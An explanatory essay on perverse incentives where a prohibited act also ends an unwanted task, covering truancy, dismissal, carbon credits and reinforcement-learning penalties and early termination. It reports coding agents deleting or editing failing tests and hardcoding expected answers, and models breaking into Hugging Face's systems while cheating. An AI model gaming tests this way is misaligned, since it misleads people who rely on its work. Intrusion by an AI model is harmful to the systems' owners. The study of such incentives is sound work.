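# Perverse incentives when a prohibited act also removes an unwanted task

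## How a punished act can bring relief

A perverse incentive encourages the behaviour its designers wanted to prevent. One kind arises when committing a punished act also frees someone from something unwelcome. For example, a pupil who dislikes school plays truant, and the school suspends him. The school means the suspension as a penalty, but it keeps him at home for several more days, which gives him more of what he wanted. Employers and armies can create the same problem. So can engineers who train AI systems, when breaking a rule ends a task on which the system is losing points.

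The Hechinger Report's *When the punishment is the same as the crime*, a 2022 investigation of schools in Arizona, describes one such pupil. Guadalupe Hernandez, a Phoenix boy with attention disorders and separation anxiety, began asking the grandmother who raised him to let him skip school when he was in kindergarten, and she often agreed. In first grade, by his account, the school suspended him at home for two days because of his absences. He returned when the suspension ended, stayed away again the next day, and later said it had made him even less willing to attend. The district would not discuss him, citing student privacy laws. The Hechinger Report's *Suspensions for missing class prevalent beyond Arizona* (2024) found that schools in a dozen other states also suspend students for missing class.

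Four terms help describe such cases. A *burden* is a task, duty or continuing cost that the actor would rather not have. *Release* is the end or reduction of that burden, whatever the cause. A *sanction* is the official response to a prohibited act, such as a fine, a dismissal, a negative reward or a shutdown. A *permitted exit* is an allowed way to leave or refuse the task, such as asking for a break or lodging an objection.

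Whether a task is a burden depends on the person. DaMarion Green, a 16-year-old quoted in the same Arizona investigation, was suspended about four times for arriving late and fell behind each time because he could not ask his teachers questions. He wanted the lessons, so suspension was a loss to him. Lucky Arvizo, an Arizona principal, said that suspended students realise the matter is serious and change their behaviour. That may well be true of pupils like Green but not of pupils like Hernandez.

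Many school punishments do not get a pupil out of lessons. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a systematic review, defines suspension as an official sanction that removes a child from normal schooling, so it leaves out detention, extra work and loss of privileges. Detention after school gives a pupil who hates lessons no relief and lengthens his day. Suspension inside the school gives partial relief. At Green's school, pupils suspended this way miss lessons but must stay in the building, working silently in a separate room all day.

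### Two routes to release

In *release by the act*, the prohibited act removes the burden whether or not anyone notices the act. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an example involving coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision. An agent that has to make a program pass its unit tests, which are small automatic checks, may delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The test can then no longer fail, so the agent avoids the repair, at least until somebody restores the file. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into the program, and observed explicit cheating by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

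In *release by the sanction*, the burden ends only because someone detects the act and the response removes the actor from the task. Suppose a worker who wants to leave his job insults a customer, and his employer dismisses him. If nobody had reported the insult, he would still have the job. He is also permitted to resign, but misconduct becomes tempting when resigning would leave him worse off than dismissal, for example because his contract requires long notice or the repayment of a training grant.

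Closer checking makes the coding agent's deletion less attractive, because the deletion works best when nobody notices it. The worker needs his employer to notice, so closer checking only makes his dismissal more certain. Truancy can bring relief in both ways. A skipped day frees the pupil from that day's lessons even if no teacher takes the register, and a suspension adds further days off, but only if the school finds out.

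An eligibility rule can release someone from an unwanted task even if nobody intended it as a punishment or a favour. If an army refuses recruits with criminal convictions to keep unreliable people away from weapons, a man who dreads conscription can escape it by getting convicted of petty theft. His release depends on detection, as the worker's does, but the court sets the sentence and the army sets the exclusion, so doubling the fine would not affect his exemption. If the army also excuses anyone with a damaged hand without asking the cause, a recruit can gain release by injuring his own hand, whether or not anyone detects what he did.

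### Weak penalties and bounties

Some penalties fail only because they are too small. A fisherman takes more than his quota because the extra fish are worth more than the fine. He gains nothing from the fine itself, so a large enough fine, reliably enforced, will stop him. The suspended truant is harder to deter this way, because suspending him for three days instead of one also gives him two more days at home. The longer suspension is a stronger deterrent only if it adds more to what he loses than to what he gains. A different penalty, such as losing his place on the football team, would not give him time away from school.

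When the prohibited act itself removes the task, a perverse incentive is harder to distinguish from a weak penalty. A fine for deleting tests does not itself free anyone from work, so a larger fine deters more, as usual, and the problem may simply be that the penalty is too small compared with the burden of the task.

Bounties go wrong for another reason, which is that people can create more of a problem in order to be paid for removing it. No contemporary record supports the usual example, in which people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. The carbon market offers firmer evidence. Under the Kyoto Protocol, chemical plants could earn saleable credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less of the gas in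 periods when they could claim no credits. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants, where waste gas rose dramatically after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

A bounty creates the motive to produce the unwanted thing, and whoever pays it can end that motive by stopping payment. The truant's motive comes from the burden, so it exists before the school does anything to him. Lightening the burden is therefore a possible remedy, one with no counterpart in the carbon market. By his own account, Hernandez began to attend consistently once he had counselling, tutoring and medication that worked. He had also moved to a foster family and a new school by then, so it is unclear from his case which change mattered.

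### What the evidence must establish

A claim that relief explains a prohibited act needs evidence for three links:

- the actor finds the task unwelcome;
- the prohibited act removes it, directly or through the sanction;
- the actor chooses the act because it removes the task.

Hernandez's story supports the first two. He pleaded with his grandmother to get him out of school early, and the suspension did keep him out. The story is mixed on why he stayed away. He did so to be at home, so his absences fit release by the act. But nothing suggests he was trying to bring on a suspension, and a kindergartner probably did not foresee one.

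Motive is usually the hardest element to show, because a prohibited act can bring relief that played no part in the decision. One Arizona pupil, for example, was suspended after her school bus arrived late. The best evidence comes from changing the rules so that the act no longer ends the task, while keeping the penalty and everything else the same. If the act then becomes rarer, relief was probably part of the reason for it. A rougher test is to offer a permitted way out of the task. An actor who only wanted to escape the task should use the permitted way out and stop committing the prohibited act.

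Zhong and colleagues ran something close to this second test on models from 2025. They altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In the ordinary set-up, the agent kept receiving reports of failure and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let it submit a flag asking for human help, which ended the run at once. With this option, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 9% of tasks, down from 54%, and OpenAI's o3 cheated on 12%, down from 49%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

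We would expect this result if GPT-5 had been cheating to get out of an impossible task, but it is weak evidence for that explanation. The flag also gave the models a clear instruction about what to do with a faulty test, and on a simpler set of problems, stricter wording alone cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Cheating also earns a pass, so the experiment cannot show whether models cheated to pass or to be finished with the task.

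### Reward, episodes and termination

Many learned systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which, in the words of OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, teaches agents to solve tasks "by trial and error". The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates the current state of the environment. A negative reward is a penalty. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* calls the *return*. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook.

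An *episode* is one run of the task. *Termination* ends the episode, so the agent receives no later rewards or penalties. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models termination as a move to a final state where every further reward is zero. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1.

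A reward of zero is better than a series of negative rewards, so an agent can gain by ending an episode early. Suppose a simulated robot loses one point per step and has ten steps of work left. If it enters a forbidden zone, it loses five points and the episode ends. Finishing the work brings a total of −10 and entering the zone brings −5, so training favours the violation. The discount factor can change this result. At 0.9, the ten steps of work count as a loss of about 6.5 points, which is still more than the penalty. At 0.5, they count as a loss of only about 2 points, and training no longer favours the violation because most of the losses it would avoid are too far ahead to matter.

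*Reward Learning with Trees (2022)* describes "perverse incentives" to cut episodes short when rewards before the end are negative, and to prolong them when those rewards are positive. The paper deliberately uses negative rewards for a simulated landing task, because episodes of that task generally ended in success. A penalty per step is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes one when a forbidden act ends the episode with a smaller total penalty than doing the work.

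For the robot, "unwelcome" means only that continuing lowers the total compared with stopping. The robot can also learn to link the act with relief without feeling anything or planning to escape. Early in training, it moves more or less at random. In some runs it happens to enter the forbidden zone, and those runs end with a better total than the rest. Training then makes the movements that led there more likely, and after enough runs the robot heads for the zone directly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes simple learning programs as finding high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident" and repeating it because it scored well. The robot enters the zone because doing so ends the loss from continuing, in the sense that this effect made the behaviour common.

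This pattern has appeared in imitation learning, where a system learns its rewards from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents given negative rewards in a task with several possible endings finished their episodes sooner and succeeded less often than agents given neutral rewards.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a related theoretical result for agents that plan. These idealised agents choose whichever action has the highest expected reward, and death is defined as the point after which an agent perceives and does nothing more. Martin and colleagues proved that such an agent values death at exactly zero, although that value is not written into it. If its rewards are all negative and it knows how its environment works, it will take an action that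 leads to certain death whenever one is available. No computer could run these agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently.

### Harmful acts and broken rules

Some prohibited acts do little damage beyond breaking a rule. When an employee leaves a quiet office an hour early without permission, for example, most of the harm would disappear if the employer allowed early departures. Giving people a permitted way to leave can completely solve a problem like this.

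Other acts do damage whatever the motive. Deleting a test can leave a faulty program that looks sound, which harms the people who rely on it even if the agent only "wanted" to be done with the task. Rogero's cases range from cheating on programming tests to the attacks of July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and several other victims. Those models were apparently trying to cheat on a test rather than escape a task, but the victims would have been no better off if escape had been the motive.

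A harmful act also limits how others can respond. A school can stop suspending truants once it sees that suspension rewards them. But the operator of an AI system that has just damaged something usually has to stop the system, even if being stopped is the release that made the act worthwhile. Because the damage is already done by then, prevention has to come earlier, either from a permitted exit that has fewer drawbacks for the system than the harmful act or from a barrier that blocks the act. But barriers have gaps. When Zhong and colleagues prevented agents from changing the test files, the agents could still write programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

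## Formal models of when a penalty fails to deter

Whether an actor gains from a prohibited act depends on the value of being released from the task (b), the loss from the sanction (f) and the chance that someone detects the act (p). The simplest model measures b and f in the same units and assumes that the actor cares only about the average outcome, so a one-in-five chance of losing 10 counts as a loss of 2. The model assigns a value of zero to staying in the task.

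In release by the act, the actor gains b whether or not the act is detected and loses f only if it is, so the act is worth b − pf. In release by the sanction, the actor both gains b and loses f only if the act is detected, so the act is worth p(b − f).

Suppose b is 10 and f is 6. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the deletion is worth 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 to it when the chance of detection is 0.2, and 5.2 when the chance is 0.8. If a worker insults a customer because he wants to be dismissed, the insult is worth 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 to him when the chance of detection is 0.2, and 3.2 when it is 0.8. Raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore makes the deletion less attractive but the insult four times as attractive. Better detection encourages the insult whenever b exceeds f.

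A truant avoids school both by skipping the day and by being suspended if he is caught. If a skipped day is worth 3 to him, and a suspension gives him 10 in relief but harms him by 6 in other ways, then skipping is worth 3 + 4p on average, where p is the probability that he is caught and suspended. A school that takes the register more carefully raises p, which makes skipping more attractive to him.

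### Severity and certainty

To deter the deletion, f has to exceed b/p, which is 50 when p is 0.2 and 12.5 when p is 0.8. Only the product of p and f matters, so an authority that halves its checks can compensate by doubling the fine. To deter the insult, f has to exceed b, which is 10, however often the authority checks.

The trade-off between severity and certainty comes from the economics of crime, whose classic text is Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, cite it for the rational-choice framework standard in economic work on law enforcement. They also explain why punishments look cheaper than rewards in simple settings. An authority pays a reward each time someone complies, but a punishment that deters everyone never has to be carried out. That advantage disappears when the punishment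 releases a worker from an unwanted task. The worker breaks the rule to be dismissed, so the employer bears the cost of the dismissal as well as the harm to the customer.

Weaker detection does little to help in the worker's case either, because he can try again. If each insult has a 0.2 chance of getting him dismissed, he needs five on average, compared with 1.25 if the chance is 0.8. Each attempt is worth less to him when detection is poor, but if he persists, he insults more customers before he is dismissed.

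The size of f is also limited. A person who owns 30 cannot pay a fine of 50, so at a detection rate of 0.2 no fine will stop him from taking a release worth 10. Heavy sanctions also hurt people who broke a rule because they could not keep it. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci regard this as a main weakness of punishment when the lawmaker does not know what each person can do. The Arizona pupil whose school bus arrived late would have lost more under a harsher rule and would still have been late.

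### Dismissal and the value of the job

Dismissal is a special case because it both punishes the worker and frees him from the unwanted work. Here f is what he loses, mainly pay above what he could get elsewhere, and b is the effort and boredom he escapes. The job is worth keeping if f exceeds b. If b is larger, he gains by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal does not deter him.

In Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 model of unemployment, workers put in effort because the job pays better than being out of work. Without that gap, the threat of dismissal would not deter shirking. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci describe a 1974 version of this argument by Becker and George Stigler, which concerned corrupt officials. Investigators rarely caught such officials, and the usual sanction was dismissal. Becker and Stigler therefore proposed paying law-enforcement officials more than the going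 rate, so that they would lose more if dismissed.

A worker with a bad job can also resign, so the cost of the permitted exit has to enter the comparison.

### Permitted exits and return to the task

Let e be the burden of taking the permitted exit, such as the notice a worker must serve or the training grant he must repay. Leaving that way is worth b − e, which is better than escaping through the prohibited act when e is less than pf. The coding agent in the example will therefore use a permitted exit only if e is less than 1.2 at the lower detection rate, or 4.8 at the higher one.

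The worker will accept a much more burdensome exit. Resigning is better for him than the insult when e is less than b − p(b − f), which is 9.2 at the lower detection rate and 6.8 at the higher one. When p is low, an insult is unlikely to get him dismissed, so even a burdensome resignation is better. If detection is certain, both of them prefer the exit only when it is less burdensome than the sanction.

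If the exit carries a burden (e) of 5 and the probability of detection is 0.8, the worker resigns, because resigning is worth 5 to him and the insult has an expected value of only 3.2. The coding agent still deletes the test, because the deletion is worth 5.2. An exit that looks generous can therefore fail to deter an act that brings release by itself. The help flag in Zhong and colleagues' experiment kept e low by ending the run at once, although an agent that used it also gave up its chance of a pass.

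These figures apply only if the exit always works. If making a request reduces the payoff by 2 and requests succeed half the time, the expected payoff is only 3, slightly less than for the insult at the higher detection rate. Managers who often refuse such requests can make misconduct the better option without changing any penalty.

Another remedy is to send the actor back to the task. If the employer punishes the insult but keeps the worker on, being caught no longer frees him from the work. The b in p(b − f) becomes zero and the insult is worth −pf, so better detection deters again. The coding agent can be sent back only if the deletion is detected, for example when someone restores the test and makes the agent repair the fault. The agent still avoids the task with probability 1 − p, so the deletion is worth (1 − p)b − pf. This is negative once p exceeds b/(b + f), or 0.625 in the example.

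| Value of the act when b = 10 and f = 6 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Release by the act | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Release by the act, with return to the task on detection | 6.8 | −2.8 |
| Release by the sanction | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Sanction followed by return to the task | −1.2 | −4.8 |

Returning the AI system or worker to the task is not always possible. An operator whose AI system has just damaged something may have to keep it switched off, and an employer may not risk letting the worker near customers again. The alternative is to lower b in advance by rewarding the task. A reward of 7 for finishing cuts the value of release from 10 to 3. The insult is then worth −0.6 at the lower detection rate and −2.4 at the higher one, so the worker has no reason to try it. The deletion is still worth 1.8 at the lower rate and becomes a loss only with better checking. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci recommend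 rewards where the law demands much more from some people than from others, citing modern armies that attract volunteers instead of conscripting.

### Costs that continue over time

So far b has been a given number. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the rewards the agent would receive if it continued. Suppose each step of work gives a negative reward, −c, the work never ends, and the discount factor is g. The discounted rewards from continuing add up to −(c + gc + g²c + …) = −c/(1 − g). A penalty that ends the episode deters the agent only if it is larger than c/(1 − g).

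With c = 1 and g = 0.99, the threshold is 100. A penalty of 60 is 60 times the cost per step, but the agent is still 40 better off incurring it. The threshold rises steeply with g, from 10 at g = 0.9 to 1,000 at g = 0.999. Raising the discount factor so that an agent plans further ahead therefore also raises the penalty needed to keep it working.

If the work does end, the robot has less of it to escape. With g at 0.99, a hundred steps that each lose 1 point add up to a discounted loss of about 63 points. Without discounting, the robot that can leave through a forbidden zone for a 5-point penalty gains by doing so only while more than five steps of work remain. The incentive to leave is strongest at the start of a long task and fades near the end, but it never fades if the task is impossible to finish.

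If a violation ends the episode even when undetected, and only one violation in five is penalized, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 100 to 500. If the episode ends only when someone detects the violation, the penalty needed stays at 100 whatever the detection rate.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Engineers often raise or lower every reward by the same amount for convenience, and in many tasks this doesn't change which behaviour is best. For example, if every episode lasts ten steps, adding 1 to each reward adds 10 to every total.

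Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour when the agent can end the episode early. The robot with ten steps of work left gets −10 for working and −5 for entering the forbidden zone at once. If the engineer adds 1 to every reward, the total becomes 0 for working and −4 for the violation, because the robot receives the extra point ten times if it works and only once if it enters the zone. Working is now the better choice, although the engineer changed neither the rule nor the differences between the rewards. If he adds 2 instead, each step of work earns a point, and a robot that can delay finishing gains by doing so.

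Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change how the agent's options rank, because steps after termination still count as zero. If the engineer also gave the agent the constant for every step after termination, all totals would change by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same.

A small grid world in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (chapter 17, according to Hahsler's teaching notes *MDP*) illustrates the effect. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Every step elsewhere subtracts the same small amount from the agent's total.

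Suppose first that every move succeeds. From the start, the good exit is five moves away and the bad exit four. The good exit is worth 2 points more but takes one more move, so the agent should choose the bad exit once each move loses it more than 2 points. If each move loses 3 points, for instance, the agent's total is −14 at the good exit and −13 at the bad one. In that case, the bad exit would have to be worth less than −2 to deter the agent.

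The threshold also depends on where the agent stands. In the bottom right corner, the bad exit is one move away and the good exit is four, so a deduction of about 0.67 per move is enough to make the bad exit the better choice.

In the textbook version, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips at right angles to it, according to the course page *Grid-world ad Russell*. For the square just left of the bad exit, solving the equations for the best policy without discounting gives a threshold of about 1.65. This is lower than 2 because an attempt to go up towards the good exit can slip into the bad one, or bump into the blocked square and waste a turn. The usual classroom penalty is far smaller. For example, *Optimal Policies* (Wollowski, 2020) uses a reward of −0.04 per square.

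The bad exit is always worth −1, but it becomes attractive as the penalty for staying rises. If each step instead brings a positive reward, an agent that does not discount future rewards does best by avoiding both exits forever.

### The sign of the reward

Martin and colleagues found the same dependence in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might perceive next, and these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of perceiving nothing more.

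Death always counts as zero for such an agent, so the appeal of dying depends on the range of the other rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best possible outcome.

The proofs cover rewards that all lie on one side of zero. When an agent faces both gains and losses, it has to compare the total value of the best continuation with the value of ending. An agent facing ten steps at −1 followed by a reward of 100 will carry on unless it discounts the future heavily. If ending carries a penalty, the agent prefers to end only if the best continuation is worse than the penalty. The threshold of c/(1 − g) applies when every continuation gives a reward of −c per step. Martin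 and colleagues note that a designer can also write the death state into the agent's model and choose its reward, so that the agent's preference does not depend on how the rewards happen to be scaled.

An agent that has to learn its environment can never observe its own death, so each risky step it survives makes a world without death look more likely. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows falls towards zero, even when the real danger remains. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

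This blind spot does not directly apply to the simulated robot, which trains over many episodes and can learn from an ending that AIXI could reach only once.

### How large the penalty has to be

The formula c/(1 − g) assumes that the penalty arrives as soon as the agent chooses the violation, but it often comes later. For example, a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian may already be going too fast to stop in time. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable and calculate how large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of it.

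They charge the agent a penalty C at every step for ever once it reaches an unsafe state, so the total is C/(1 − g) from that moment. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards for a step of ordinary work, and let H be the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the violation. The agent will always choose safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/g^H − r_max.

If every step of work costs exactly c, the highest and lowest rewards are both −c. The condition reduces to C > c, and the total penalty must exceed c/(1 − g), as before. If the rewards range from −1 to 0 and g is 0.99, the total penalty must exceed 100 when it arrives immediately, about 111 when the violation may come 10 steps later, and about 273 when it may come 100 steps later. The threshold rises with delay because discounting shrinks a later penalty and the agent may collect the highest rewards in the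 meantime.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. An engineer has to specify which states are unsafe, and the results of actions can't depend on chance. An irrecoverable state must lead to a violation within H steps whatever the agent does, and an agent in a safe state must always have some way to stay safe.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to environments with randomness, but it has a gap. When the safer action also carries some risk, a larger penalty makes that action look worse too. Raising the penalty can satisfy their inequality only if a dangerous action's discounted chance of an early violation exceeds the risk they tolerate in a safe action, but under their definitions the chance of an early violation cannot exceed the tolerated risk.

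Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. They prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can and does the task as well as safety allows. They too assume that actions have fixed results, that rewards are bounded, and that a system that can no longer avoid failure will fail within a known maximum time.

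One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses one point for every moment on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains a point for every moment of the fall and then breaks. With the shelf length and speed used in the paper's plots, and a robot that looks about one unit of time ahead, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 to deter the robot from driving off if the fall lasts one unit of time. The threshold rises to 13.7 for a fall of two units and 39 for three.

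Making the agent more farsighted can lower or raise the threshold. For a fall lasting one unit, an agent that looks half a unit ahead needs a penalty of about 6.9 because it gives little weight to the crash. An agent that looks two units ahead needs 4.3. At ten units, the threshold rises to 5.4 because the agent gives more weight to the long trip across the shelf. The simple formula does not capture the higher threshold for shortsighted agents because it includes no delay before the penalty.

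Massiani and colleagues also examined a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only arrival at the right orbit, any penalty above zero was enough to deter failure. When they instead deducted up to 2 points per step in total for moving fast and using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136. The deductions were meant to encourage smooth flying, but they also made some safe positions less attractive than positions from which failure was unavoidable. Adding small deductions to a task can therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

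### The drawbacks of a very large penalty

If the exact threshold is hard to calculate, the penalty can be set far above any plausible value for it. In theory, this does no harm under Massiani and colleagues' assumptions, because a perfect agent never incurs the penalty and so loses nothing when it grows.

Real agents have to learn, and large penalties can make that harder. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties may cause numerical problems and discourage exploration. When Thomas and colleagues tried larger penalties on simulated robots, the robots broke the safety rules less often but took longer to earn good rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore looks for the smallest penalty that keeps the chance of reaching unsafe states as low as possible. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for neural networks, which only approximate the values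 in the proofs.

Penalties are also poorly suited to cases where a designer accepts some risk. In a two-action example, Massiani and colleagues let an agent take a rewarding but dangerous action up to one time in ten. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the dangerous action, and if it is above 10, the agent never does. At exactly 10, the dangerous and safe actions are worth the same, so the agent may take the dangerous one at any frequency. No penalty therefore reliably produces the one-in-ten rate the designer wanted.

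### Ranking violations before reward

A designer could avoid searching for a threshold by changing how the agent compares actions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on teaching agents to follow rules, Alcaraz (2026) considers and rejects two simple schemes. One subtracts a penalty for each violation. Alcaraz argues that if rewards are unbounded, a large enough reward may always outweigh the penalty. Thomas et al. and Massiani et al. avoid this objection by assuming that rewards are bounded.

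The other scheme multiplies the reward by zero whenever the agent breaks a rule. This works as a punishment only if the reward is positive. In an unpleasant task, a step that would have brought −10 brings 0 if the agent commits a violation, so the agent gains 10 by breaking the rule. A second violation adds no further penalty, because zero times zero is still zero. Multiplying by a half has the same problem, since −10 then becomes −5.

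Alcaraz instead has the agent keep two separate estimates for every action, one of future reward and one of future violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, an autonomous taxi can stop illegally on the road to pick up a customer, for a reward of 100, or speed to a nearby parking spot, for 80. It can also drive there legally, at 50 km/h for 60 or at 30 km/h for 40. The taxi rules out stopping on the road and speeding because each breaks a rule, and then drives at 50 km/h.

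For an agent that wants to escape a burden, this ranking acts like a penalty of unlimited size. However bad the task is, a violation cannot rank first if another action has a lower expected count of violations. This holds even when detection is poor. If the program that judges the agent misses four violations in five, an action that is sure to be a violation still has an expected count of 0.2, so an action with a count of zero ranks above it. At that detection rate, an ordinary penalty would have to be five times the value of escaping the task.

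The ranking deters violations less reliably once the designer relaxes it. Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance margin for designers who find the strict version too rigid. With a margin of 0.3, an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 beats one with no violations and a reward of 10. The same margin would permit an act that always breaks the rule if the judge detects it only one time in five.

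The incentive to escape can also return when an agent minimizes expected violations before it considers reward. Suppose each of ten steps of work carries a 20% risk of a minor breach, which makes two expected violations. A forbidden act that ends the episode counts as one violation and prevents further breaches, so the agent prefers it to the work. Alcaraz suggests that designers can give rules different weights. If the forbidden act counted as ten minor breaches, the agent would keep working.

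An agent may also find a way to make the rule stop applying, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. He describes a version of Pac-Man in which the agent may not eat ghosts, except an orange ghost next to it, in self-defence. Eating ghosts brings extra reward, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ones. Alcaraz also gives a human example, the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which observers attributed partly to dog owners being allowed outside.

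The ranking cannot catch such behaviour because the agent commits no violation. Alcaraz proposes holding an agent responsible for an exception if the action it chose made the exception more likely than its other options would have. In the case of the army that excuses anyone with a damaged hand, this test would deny the exemption to a recruit who injured himself on purpose, but not to one hurt in an accident he could not have avoided.

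## Simulated agents trained with penalties and early termination

Engineers who train simulated robots often end an episode as soon as the robot breaks a safety limit. The simulator detects every violation, so this sanction always releases the robot from the rest of its task. Ending the episode punishes a robot that is earning points but benefits one that is losing them, so only an added penalty can deter a robot that is losing points.

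In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for stopping as soon as the agent breaks the limit. An agent that has learned the task properly never breaks the limit, so it does not need to know what to do afterwards. Stopping also saves training time that the agent would otherwise spend in places it should never enter. A walking robot, for example, learns little about walking while it lies on the floor.

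The early-termination method starts from the constrained decision process, a standard model in which some steps carry a cost. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost within a budget. In the early-terminated version, once the agent's total cost exceeds the budget, it moves to a final state and receives one last reward, r_e. This makes the limit part of the reward, so engineers can train the agent with ordinary algorithms.

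### How low the last reward has to be

Sun and colleagues prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated version is also the best policy that respects the limit. The proof covers deterministic environments and compares S, the most the agent can earn in a whole episode without a violation, with U, the most it can earn before a violation ends the episode. The agent respects the limit if S is greater than U + r_e, so r_e has to be below S − U.

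If safe work earns 5 points and a reckless run earns 12 before it ends, r_e has to be below −7 for the reckless run to score less than safe work. For the robot with ten steps of work at −1 each, r_e has to be below −10. The same comparison gives the threshold c/(1 − g) for endless work.

One test is a maze with lava. The agent starts in the centre and has 32 steps to reach a goal at the edge. It gets 30 points for every step it spends on the goal and loses 0.1 for every step elsewhere. Stepping into lava ends the episode and gives a reward, r_e, of −10. An agent that wanders for the whole episode loses only 3.2 points, so stepping into the lava offers no advantage.

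In the other tasks, r_e was −1. With that value in the maze, an agent that walked into lava after five steps would have lost about 1.5 points, less than half the loss from wandering, so early training would have favoured walking into lava until the agent happened to find the goal. The theorem does not address this because it concerns only the best policy, which collects 30 points a step. A termination reward can therefore satisfy the theorem and still make a violation attractive to an agent that has not yet learned the task.

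Setting r_e very low also has a drawback. Sun and colleagues varied it in three navigation tasks where a simulated point or car collects rewards among hazards. Lower values made the agents hit fewer hazards but also collect less reward.

### What early termination gains and loses

Ending episodes early can speed up learning because the agent has fewer states to explore. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the reward an algorithm misses while it is learning. If 40 of an environment's 100 states are forbidden, and an agent that enters one can never leave the forbidden region, the worst-case regret without early termination is at least 100/61 (about 1.6) times the worst-case regret with it.

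The agent also sees less of its environment, which makes it harder to learn what to do in unfamiliar places. Sun and colleagues added a small memory network that summarises the agent's last few steps. With both changes, the agent succeeded in all ten runs of an easy maze and eight of ten runs of a hard one. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded in two of ten runs on each. Of two algorithms designed for constrained problems, one succeeded in four runs of the easy maze and none of the hard one, and the other succeeded in three runs of the easy maze and one of the hard one.

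Early termination mattered even more for simulated walking. A one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid all learned to move when falling ended the episode. Without that rule, none of them learned, whether or not they had the memory network. These tasks normally include an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for every step, which adds up to 1,000 points for the hopper and walker and 5,000 for the humanoid. The bonus discourages falling for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward can keep a robot working. Sun and colleagues removed it during training, so a fall meant losing a point and all later reward for moving forward.

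Early termination fails when the agent has to violate a constraint to do its task. Sun and colleagues describe a map where the agent starts inside a forbidden ring and may cross it once. If that crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring. In their navigation tests, they ended episodes at the first violation even though the official limits were 25 and 50. Their agents still earned more reward than the alternatives.

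### Ending an episode by degrees

Immediate termination also fails when an agent breaks some limit on almost every early step. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in Solo-12, a small four-legged robot trained in simulation with more than 60 limits on its joints, feet and body. When any violation ended the episode, the robot's average reward was zero. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

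CaT stands for "Constraints as Terminations". It replaces the ending with a probability of ending, called d here, which grows with the size of the violation. At each step of training, the program does the following:

1. It measures how far the robot has exceeded each limit.
2. It divides each excess by a running average of the largest recent excess for that limit, and caps the result at 1.
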